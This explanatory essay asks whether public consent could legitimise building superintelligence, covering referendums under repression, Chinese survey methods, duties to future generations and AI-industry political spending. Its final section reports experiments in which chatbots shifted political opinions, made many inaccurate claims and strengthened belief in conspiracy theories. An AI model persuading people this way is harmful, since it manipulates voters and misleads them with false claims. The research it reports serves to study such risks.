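On September 2, 2024, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev scheduled the referendum for only five weeks later. The ballot question was "Do you agree with the construction of a nuclear power plant in Kazakhstan?" Officially, 71.12% of voters said yes and 26.15% said no, according to Interfax's *NPP construction in Kazakhstan backed by 71.12% of voters* (2024). Turnout was almost 64%, so about 45% of the electorate voted yes. The result would have passed both a 60% threshold and Parliament's requirement for Scotland in 1979 that 40% of the electorate vote yes.

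CIVICUS Monitor's *Crackdown on dissent over nuclear power plant* describes how the authorities treated the plant's opponents. The energy minister called them unpatriotic and said his ministry was complaining to the police. Police detained an activist at a public hearing on the plant, and he spent 15 days in custody. The justice ministry refused to register a movement called "Stop the NPP". According to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *Kazakhstan*, officials reportedly turned down 45 requests to hold rallies on the day of the vote. In August 2025 a court convicted five opponents under a law against mass riots, restricted their freedom for four years and banned them from public activities for five.

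Measuring opinion independently was also risky. Courts fined an activist about €105 for publishing the results of his own survey, and a newspaper editor about €210 for video interviews with local residents. A sociologist planned a telephone survey to check the turnout and the result, but the election commission refused to accredit it.

Observers disagreed about the vote. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2024), whose members include Russia and China, sent 13 observers to 31 polling stations and declared the referendum "open, free and legitimate". Mazorenko, Kurmangazinova and colleagues (2024), in *Less Active, More Disappointed*, collected counts, also for 31 stations, from independent observers and other sources and found that 57% had voted no. Neither group of stations represents all 10,325 in the country, and many of those with independent counts were in large cities, where opposition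 may have been stronger. But in RFE/RL's *Amid Clampdown On Dissent, Kazakh Voters 'Support' Nuclear Power Plant*, one observer said that about 500 of the 2,438 voters registered at his station had come, while officials reported a turnout of 70%.

The yes side might have won an honest vote, but the government made it impossible to find out. Omarova (2024), in *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Dissent Ahead of Nuclear Referendum*, cites a 2023 poll that found 48.6% in favour and 37.7% against, and a 2024 poll by a government-backed institute that found 53.1% and 32.5%. Excluding undecided respondents, support was 56% and 62%. The ballot also left out who would build the plant. Some opponents feared dependence on Russia, and in 2025 the government chose Russia's state nuclear company to lead the project.

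Conditions had not improved by the next referendum, on a new constitution in March 2026. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, heard before the vote that an organised "no" campaign was unrealistic because people were censoring themselves. A journalist had already been fined for asking on social media whether people would vote, a question that six people had replied to.

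### What Chinese people say about AI

China matters far more than Kazakhstan here because Chinese companies might be able to build superintelligence. Surveys suggest that the Chinese public likes AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* quotes Stanford University figures showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, found that only 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Survey*, an article on how elite Chinese students see the risks of AI, contrasts this with a poll in which 51% of Americans supported a pause. But about 91% of the Chinese respondents wanted mandatory rules on ethics and safety for large models used in social services.

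Asterisk doubts that all of the apparent enthusiasm for AI is real. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state industry, in a reform that the government presented as inevitable. Many people concluded that anyone who missed the next big change would be left behind. Someone who calls AI beneficial might therefore mean that it is useful, or that ignoring it would be risky.

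Chinese respondents object to some uses of AI, though it is safer for them to criticise businesses than the Communist Party. In a 2021 survey of 1,515 people by a state media outlet, 87% opposed facial recognition in commercial areas, according to The Star's *Survey* (2021).

None of these surveys asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, though the subject isn't taboo. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development*, an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi, under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

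### Asking without making anyone answer

Social or political pressure can lead people to publicly state opinions they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification." Researchers try to get around it with list experiments, which don't require anyone to say whether they agree with a sensitive item. They give one random group a list of harmless items and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive item. If the first group agrees with 2.1 items on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive item.

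*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018, shortly after China removed its presidential term limit. The last row excludes people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question about the term limit.

| View | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Trust the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% |
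| Support removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% |

These results give an estimate of how many people hid their opinion. Suppose everyone who really holds the approved view says so. If a share *s* of people hold it, and a share *f* of the rest pretend to, the share who express it is *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*. This makes *f* about 36% for the term limit and 59% for trust in the central government, so most of the people who distrusted the government said they trusted it.

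If 59% of Chinese people who are sceptical about AI also hid their opinion, the true share who think AI does more good than harm would be about 64%, rather than the 85% who say so. That is still a clear majority, so fear alone probably doesn't explain China's optimism about AI. But surveys about specific political decisions can mislead. Most people who gave an opinion on removing the term limit openly supported it, while the list experiment found no majority in favour, although its margin of error was wide enough that there might have been one. If China's leaders announced that the country needed superintelligence, a survey about superintelligence would probably resemble the one about the term limit more than the one about chatbots and other products.

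List experiments are much less precise than direct questions because they compare two averages. If the number of items people choose has a standard deviation of 0.8, a list experiment needs about ten times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question that splits people evenly. Results also vary between studies. Nicholson and Huang cite earlier Chinese studies in which the gap between direct and indirect answers ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) found conflicting evidence about which kinds of people hide their views, so pollsters can't subtract a fixed amount from every result. Hiding people's answers also doesn't correct for censorship, because someone who has never been allowed to read about a technology's dangers can honestly support it.

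### When officials listen

Chinese officials sometimes give way to public opinion. In July 2013 they announced plans for a uranium-processing plant near Jiangmen, in the southern province of Guangdong. The project would have cost 37 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, AP reported. The public had ten days to comment, according to RNZ. Officials had used a new procedure to assess whether the project would cause unrest, according to Caixin's *When a Wave of Protest Swamped a Nuclear Fuel Project* (2013). Hundreds of people protested on July 12, and the government cancelled the plant the next day.

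Protesters came back on July 14 to demand an official document confirming the cancellation, according to Global Voices' *Protests Crush Nuclear Complex Plans in Southern China* (2013). Some people online wondered which city would get the plant instead. Like the Saami, the people of Jiangmen could stop a project in one place but had no say over whether it went ahead elsewhere. A superintelligence would be even harder to stop by protest, since people can't oppose a training run they don't know about.

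Officials in Zeguo, a township of about 120,000 people in the city of Wenling, consulted residents before deciding local issues. They held four deliberative polls in five years, in which a random sample of residents discussed the issues and gave their opinions, according to USC US-China Institute's *Deliberative Democracy in China* (2008). The subjects included roads and other infrastructure, sewage, and the whole township budget for 2008. For the budget poll, organisers drew 197 people by lot and 175 took part, Study Times reported. The local government acted on the results. *Public Consultation through Deliberation in China* describes one of the Zeguo polls as the first anywhere that a government both ran itself and used to make policy.

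People in Zeguo had more influence than the British government gave people at the GM Nation? meetings, but Zeguo's officials chose the questions and could accept any of the likely answers. ChinaFile's *China's Experiment with Deliberative Democracy* explains that the Communist Party wants feedback from citizens without giving them the vote. Letting citizens decide which sewage works to build first doesn't threaten the party, but letting them refuse a technology that its leaders considered vital to national power might.

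### Would the condition handicap democracies?

Critics can argue from this that a public-support condition would bind only democracies. An American government would have to persuade voters who are free to refuse, and polls suggest most would. An authoritarian government could hold a referendum like Kazakhstan's and announce that it had met the condition. Superintelligence would then be built first in the countries where the public had the least say, and its owners might dominate everyone else. Asterisk reports a milder version of this argument, in which some analysts expect China to adopt AI faster because public anxiety holds the West back.

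The argument is sound if each country applies the condition separately. Applying it separately would also distort the vote in a democracy. Suppose a voter would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, an outcome she values at 0. She values her own country building it at −10 and a rival building it at −15. If her country refuses, the rival builds it with probability *r*, so refusing is worth −15*r* to her and agreeing is worth −10. She should vote yes if *r* is above two thirds. A majority of such voters would approve superintelligence for fear that a rival would build it, even though none of them wanted it built.

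One reply is that a ban would need international agreement anyway. If a treaty required its members to lift the ban jointly, a hesitant American public would delay Chinese companies as much as American ones. Some Chinese scientists might support such a treaty. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by a US research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes that Zeng signed the 2023 call for a pause and warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. But Zeng's warning does not commit the Chinese government. Until such a treaty existed and inspectors could check compliance, a democracy that banned superintelligence alone would have the disadvantage that critics describe.

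Another reply is that a treaty can bind a government without anyone asking its citizens. Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 Soviet nuclear warheads and gave them all up by 1995 without a referendum. The lack of a referendum made other countries no less safe, because their safety depended on whether the government kept its promise.

The second reply drops the consent requirement for people living under such governments. This does little harm while the ban lasts, because the ban doesn't expose them to a new risk of death. Lifting the ban would expose them to one, and their government's signature wouldn't show that they had accepted it. The first reply keeps the requirement in principle but gives no way to meet it in China.

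A treaty also could not ignore the votes of authoritarian governments. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. That figure counts India as an autocracy, which many would dispute. If valid agreement could come only from the other 28%, a rule requiring approval from countries with two thirds of the world's people could not be met.

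### Substitutes for a free vote

| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey that protects individual answers | Roughly how many people support a proposal, including some who would hide their opposition | What they would think without censorship |
| Official consultation, as in Zeguo | What people prefer after discussing a question officials are willing to ask | Whether they could refuse something the leadership wants |
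| Treaty duty with inspections | Whether a government is keeping its promise not to build | What its citizens want |

None of these amounts to consent or democratic authorization, but a combination could stop some governments from inventing public support. Where disagreeing is dangerous, reported opposition is much better evidence than reported support, because few people would pretend to oppose their government. A treaty could therefore let outside researchers run protected surveys before an authoritarian government voted on lifting the ban. If the researchers found that most people were opposed, the government's vote to lift it would not count.

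The government might refuse to let the researchers in, and its approval would then not count. If China did this, 17% of the world's people would live in a country that couldn't count towards approval. The treaty would still need approval from countries with two thirds of the world's population, so countries with about 80% of the remaining people would have to agree. That would make the ban harder to lift, and critics would see another vetocracy. But if the treaty accepted the government's word, it would treat 1.4 billion people as willing to risk their lives because their government said they were.

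## Whether the living can consent for future generations

Researchers can't survey people who don't exist yet, whereas they can at least try to survey people who live under an authoritarian government. About 130 million babies are born each year, so within 20 years roughly 2.5 billion people would be living with a decision on superintelligence that voters made before they were born.

Every lasting law binds people who had no say in it. Americans born this year will inherit a constitution from 1787, but they can amend it, just as Sweden's parliament could drop the nuclear phase-out that followed the 1980 referendum. A later electorate could also repeal a law that permitted superintelligence, but repeal might be useless by then, because no law can switch off a system that has escaped human control, and there would be no electorate if everyone had died.

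### Jefferson's 19 years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without using it up.

Jefferson concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after 19 years, because most of the people who had decided on it would by then be dead. He based this on a French mortality table, according to which half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. In a rich country today, the same calculation would give more than 30 years.

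Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from bankers in Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", on terms that made later generations pay interest for ever. He thought those later generations would owe nothing. They could refuse to pay, but refusing would not remove a danger that already existed.

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal old laws gives later generations less freedom than some people would claim, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. He was writing about laws that people could at least repeal in principle.

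In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison objected that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invader, benefit people not yet born. He thought it was enough that a generation's burdens not exceed the benefits it inherited. He also feared a violent struggle over property whenever the laws expired, and preferred to assume that people who don't object to a law tacitly accept it.

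Madison's method of weighing the benefits one generation leaves the next against the burdens suits superintelligence better than Jefferson's fixed expiry date for laws, because the living might leave their descendants cures as well as dangers. But it can't justify a gamble that might leave no descendants. Tacit acceptance is also doubtful, because if people couldn't change or switch off a system, their silence would be poor evidence that they accepted it.

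### What other generations would have wanted

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) explains how he applied this to saving. His just savings principle is the one that members of any generation would want earlier generations to have followed. Under this principle, a society should save while it is building just institutions, and afterwards it need only preserve them.

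Rawls's test can be extended from investment to superintelligence. Most people would probably want earlier generations to have avoided a large risk of extinction and to have preserved institutions that let people govern themselves. A system that gave one company permanent control over everybody would fail this test even if nobody died.

The first generation to save poses a problem for Rawls because it sacrifices and inherits nothing in return. In Picchio's example, every generation has 2 units of wealth if nobody saves. With saving, the first has 1, the second 3 and all later ones 5. Picchio argues that people who didn't know which generation they belonged to could reasonably gamble on saving, since the worst position is still bearable.

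This reasoning doesn't extend to a gamble with extinction. Rawls thought it was rational for people to guard against the worst outcome when they can't estimate probabilities, have little to gain by taking a risk, and might end up with something they could hardly accept. People might gain a great deal from superintelligence, but extinction meets the last condition, which Rawls suggested might be enough by itself.

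However, when the danger is extinction, the test makes the gamble look better than it is, because it asks only what people in later generations would want. Everyone in Rawls's thought experiment belongs to some generation that exists. If superintelligence kills everyone, no later generation will be there to object, but if it goes well, later generations will be glad their ancestors took the risk.

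### People who owe their existence to the vote

*The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984) raises a deeper problem with speaking of future people's claims. Parfit observes that if a couple had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so Parfit thinks that after a century or two, everyone alive would owe their existence to that policy.

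*The Further Future* (1983) describes a community that chooses a risky energy policy. The policy raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The victims would never have lived if the community had chosen a safer one. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made them worse off.

The same would be true of a vote for superintelligence that left people in the year 2300 alive but powerless. Those people might even forgive the voters. Parfit mentions a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and he admitted that his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks that such a person could waive any right to a better start in life, although not everyone would.

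Parfit still sees limits on what the living may do, because a policy can be bad even if it makes no particular person worse off. He imagines two medical programmes that would each prevent the same disability in 1,000 children a year. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. He judges the programmes equally worthwhile because he thinks what matters is how well people's lives go.

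This seems right, but it changes the argument about consent. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs that particular person. A child who is five when superintelligence is built has the same kind of claim as the stranger. Most people of the distant future do not, so the case for protecting them has to rest on how good or bad their lives would be.

It is harder still to say whom extinction would wrong besides the people it killed. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. On his view, nobody is worse off for never being born. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit tests this view by supposing that everyone chooses a thousand-year life that leaves them unable to have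 children. Human history then ends, and he asks whether that would be bad. Anyone who answers yes must find a calculation like Bostrom's incomplete, because it counts only the years of people now alive.

### What waiting is worth

People can protect later generations without knowing what they would want, by leaving choices open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) put a value on keeping choices open, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates with a forest. A community that keeps the forest can still clear it for farmland later, but one that clears it can't restore it after learning that its plants were valuable. Comparing only clearing the forest now with keeping it forever undervalues the forest, because it leaves out the option of deciding later.

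Suppose building superintelligence now would be worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −1,000 with probability 0.2, and never building it would be worth 0. The expected value of building now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Now suppose people wait, learn whether it is safe, and build only if it is. If the delay reduces the benefit by 10%, the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 = 72.

| Choice | Expected value |
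|---|---|
| Build now | −120 |
| Wait and learn for certain whether it is safe | 72 |
| Wait, but with tests that are wrong 10% of the time | 45 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0, because people should then not build |
| Wait and learn for certain, with a 10% chance of an equally bad disaster meanwhile | −35 |

Waiting can be better even when building now looks like a good bet. If the bad outcome were −300, building now would be worth +20, but waiting to learn for certain which outcome would occur would be worth +72.

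The advantage of waiting depends on learning something. With the −300 outcome, people who waited and learned nothing would have a bet worth 12 instead of 20, so they should have built at once. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example because a rival might build superintelligence in secret. In the original example, an 18% chance of an equally bad disaster during the wait would make waiting no better than building immediately.

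Nobody knows how much safety researchers would achieve in the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without further safety work, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan also notes that existing models remain dangerous during a pause.

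Sometimes people can learn what a resource holds only by starting to develop it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off California, where a company may have to drill to find out how much there is. That strengthens the case for some development. By contrast, biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without letting anyone clear it. Research on today's AI models is like studying the plants, and building a superintelligence to test it is more like drilling. An exploratory well is a small risk compared with a whole oil field, but a trial superintelligence would be safe only if its containment worked, and the trial would be needed partly to establish whether it does.

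### A ban also decides for later people

People born under a lasting ban might have wanted superintelligence. Some would die of diseases it could have cured, and nobody could undo those deaths. They would not have consented to the ban, just as people born after superintelligence was built would not have consented to building it.

Whether later generations could call it unjust that an earlier one refused superintelligence depends on what one generation owes the next. Rawls thought that once just institutions were secure, later generations were not entitled to be richer than earlier ones. On that view, a generation that preserved those institutions but refused superintelligence would have done its duty. Picchio argues for a savings principle that requires continued economic growth, and under that principle later generations would have a stronger complaint.

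Supporters of a ban can reply that later generations could lift it but couldn't reverse extinction. This is a good reply only if lifting the ban is a real possibility. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares people who keep postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Even without such hesitation, each new group of people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, or have other reasons to delay.

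Jefferson proposed that laws expire after 19 years, but under that rule a ban on superintelligence would lapse if legislators did nothing. It would be safer to require a new vote at least once in each generation and keep the ban unless the vote lifted it. Each generation could then decide for itself, though one that voted to build superintelligence might take that choice away from the next.

### Speaking for people who don't exist

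Some governments have appointed officials to speak for future people. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can advise those bodies, review their work and make recommendations, but has no veto.

Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opposed the government's plan to spend £1.4 billion on a motorway near Newport, according to The Progress Playbook (2025). The first minister cancelled the motorway in 2019 because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe may have influenced him, but he could have rejected her advice. Her successor, Derek Walker, made 46 recommendations to the government in the *Future Generations Report 2025*. The Welsh Government (2026) published a response to each, as it might for any other adviser.

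Governments can also get rid of these representatives, and the future generations they speak for cannot object. Israel's parliament created a similar commissioner in 2001, did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

In Future Design, an approach that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped develop in Japan, some ordinary people are asked to argue as if they belonged to a later generation. Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in 2017 in which groups of three could take more money for themselves and leave less for the groups that followed. When one member had to speak for later groups, 60% of groups chose the option that was better for their successors, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

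In 2015, the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, had some residents make plans as themselves and others as people living in 2060. The first group mostly wanted to fix existing problems, such as a shortage of childcare, while the second group proposed more ambitious projects that built on the town's strengths.

These results suggest that people give more weight to the future when somebody has the job of defending it. The evidence comes from decisions about small sums of money and town planning, so the effect might be weaker when participants hope that superintelligence will save their own lives. The method also shares the flaw in Rawls's test, because a participant who speaks as a citizen of 2100 assumes that people survive until then. Organisers could ask some participants to imagine a century under a ban and others a world with superintelligence, but this would still leave out futures in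 which humanity has died out.

None of this amounts to consent. A parent can consent to an operation for her daughter because the law gives her that authority, and a court can overrule her if she abuses it. She can usually accept a serious risk only for the girl's own benefit, and the girl may later hold her to account. Future people cannot authorise, correct or dismiss those who speak for them, and for most of them there isn't yet a particular person whose interests a representative could know.

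A commissioner or an imaginary citizen of 2060 can still help the living take better care of future generations. But even if the public unanimously supported superintelligence, people would waive only their own claims. Future generations would have to rely on the Statement's safety condition and on voters' willingness to wait while research was still reducing the danger.

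## Whether public support could be manufactured

Voters may be willing to wait for superintelligence, but the companies that want to build it have plenty of money to spend on changing voters' minds, and they run the chatbots that many voters use. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalling talk at the company about the need to "sell the public on AGI". This is one person's memory of remarks, not evidence of a plan. Campaigners for seat belts and women's votes also had to sell their ideas, and there is nothing wrong with doing so, but whether the resulting support counts depends on how campaigners win it.

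### When agreement stops counting

A patient hasn't validly consented to surgery if the surgeon lied about the odds. Similarly, if developers told voters that the risk of catastrophe was one in a million when their own tests suggested one in a hundred, voters who approved wouldn't have consented to the risk they faced.

Concealed sponsorship can mislead people without a single false statement. Suppose a nurse on TikTok says that America must build superintelligence before China does. Her followers would probably trust her less if they knew that an AI company had paid her.

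It is harder to say when a campaign is too one-sided. If supporters spend $100 million and opponents spend $1 million, most voters may hear only the supporters' case, even if every advertisement is true and names its sponsor. But a side may have more money because more people agree with it. The imbalance matters most when it keeps voters from hearing the other side's best arguments.

Pressure changes votes without changing minds. An employer applies pressure by warning that the office will close unless the town votes yes, and Kazakhstan's authorities applied it by detaining and fining opponents of the nuclear plant.

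Support won through open persuasion still counts. This would be the case if a company put its name on its advertisements, reported the risk as its own researchers see it, argued against opponents who could afford to reply, and then won the vote. One rough test is whether people would still agree after learning exactly how the campaign had persuaded them.

### Leading the Future

The industry's largest campaign group so far is Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai,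 2026) puts the total from these donors and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm at $125 million.

The group wants light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI. Its record shows how the industry might campaign, but it does not show how a vote on superintelligence would go, because the group has not asked voters to approve it.

Many of the network's advertisements didn't mention AI. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online campaigns, found that one arm of the network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". This tactic would be little use in a referendum on superintelligence, where the subject is on the ballot. But it could help elect legislators who would later lift a ban, without voters having considered the question.

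Some of the money was hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The group's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, paid for undisclosed influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram, according to a WIRED investigation cited in Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from one of the industry's critics.

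Another accusation rests on weaker evidence. A reporter called "Michael Chen" emailed the advocacy group Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was a bot working for an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the industry. Johnston also found links between the site and a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun". Obsolete reports that OpenAI denies any corporate link to the super PAC or its nonprofit arm and says it has given money to neither.

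### What the money bought in 2026

The biggest fight was a June Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim much of a victory.

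In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

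A high success rate can hide such failures. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which the AI groups modelled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92%. But White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups mostly avoided close contests in the general election. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to these contests by late October.

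Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, both say that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, though Hashim counts one such race and Gage counts three. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, although in an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

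### Campaigns for restriction

By Gage's count, groups that favour restrictions on AI spent $44.4 million on the elections, while groups on the industry's side, which want light regulation, spent $27.9 million.

Public First has some of the same faults as its rival. Its advertisements also often didn't mention AI, and they praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The nonprofit behind it doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed its gifts of $40 million and stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections. But a restricted gift can still help an election campaign if it frees other donations to be spent on the campaign. Because Anthropic develops AI, Public First can't be treated as independent of the industry. Public First also wants AI to be regulated rather than banned.

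The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement, said in February that it could spend up to $8 million on a campaign for AI safety rules, starting in five states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). This is ordinary advocacy, since the institute openly puts its name to the campaign. But the institute also published the poll showing 64% support for its position, and an organisation that campaigns for a position shouldn't be the one to certify that the public shares it.

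ControlAI is the most direct about its aim, which is an international ban on superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI a real chance of winning the ban within a few years. When the plan was posted on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader objected that the 10% figure came from a footnote that attributed it mostly to "gut feeling". The reader withdrew the objection after the title was changed.

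The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, another safety group, found that people rank extinction lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. Campaigners may reasonably talk about jobs, since the Statement's preamble mentions them. But they would mislead voters if they suggested that banning superintelligence would lower electricity bills.

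Opponents of the industry sometimes exaggerate as well. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign against the super PAC Leading the Future, says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the PAC. The PAC's known founders and donors include an OpenAI executive and a co-founder of Palantir, but the executive's job and donations don't make it an OpenAI group.

| Campaign | Main backers | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
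| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm and the Brockmans | $125 million received from them | Lost nearly all its close general-election races |
| Public First | Anthropic and individual donors | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit | Its Democrats won in November; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Part of the $44.4 million | All ten candidates they opposed in November lost |
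| Protect What's Human | Future of Life Institute | Up to $8 million | No single vote to win |
| ControlAI | Its own donors | Seeks $50 million a year | No ban so far |

Campaigners could manufacture opposition to superintelligence as well as support for it. A vote to allow it still needs closer examination than a vote against it, because a later vote could lift a ban that people had been tricked into keeping but might come too late to reverse an approval. But both sides should campaign under the same rules.

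### How often heavy spending fails

The industry's losses fit earlier research. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that advertising and personal contact had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, so campaigning rarely changes their minds.

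That is less reassuring about a vote on superintelligence. Kalla and Broockman noted that campaigns do persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels give voters less guidance. Three California votes show how much the results can vary.

In 2010 the electricity company PG&E spent about $46 million on a measure that would have made it harder for local governments to set up rival suppliers. Opponents spent around $100,000, and the measure still lost with 47% of the vote. A September 2012 poll found 61% of voters in favour of labelling genetically modified food. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million against the proposal, roughly five times as much as its supporters, and it failed with 49%. In 2020 Uber and other companies spent more than $200 million to exempt their drivers from a state employment law, and won with 59%.

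Spending money often works better for raising doubts about a change than for winning support for one. If a ban were in force, the companies would be the ones seeking a change, so they would have the harder task. Uber's victory shows that a campaign with enough money can still succeed.

### What chatbots add

Unlike television advertisements, chatbots can answer a person's objections. In the largest experiments so far, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not discussed the issue with a model.

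On average, a conversation with a model moved people about 9 points towards the model's side. A version tuned to be as persuasive as possible moved them 16 points, and moved those who initially disagreed 26 points. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims.

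About 30% of the checkable claims made by the most persuasive version were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling models to use false information didn't make them more convincing, so the errors seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people believed them. A voter can't easily tell which claims are false during a conversation.

Hause Lin and colleagues published similar experiments on real elections in *Nature* the same month. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The researchers also found large effects on opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which resembles a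 vote on superintelligence more closely than a presidential election does. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

In January 2026, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model could strengthen belief in the theory about as effectively as it could weaken it, and its ordinary safety training did little to prevent this. It became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A corrective conversation afterward reversed the new beliefs.

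These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. The table assumes that 40% remains and, very roughly, that a point on the agreement scale equals a percentage point of the vote.

| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Average model, same day | Average model, a month later | Most persuasive model, same day | Most persuasive model, a month later |
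|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 points | 1.8 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 9.0 points | 3.6 | 16.0 | 6.4 |

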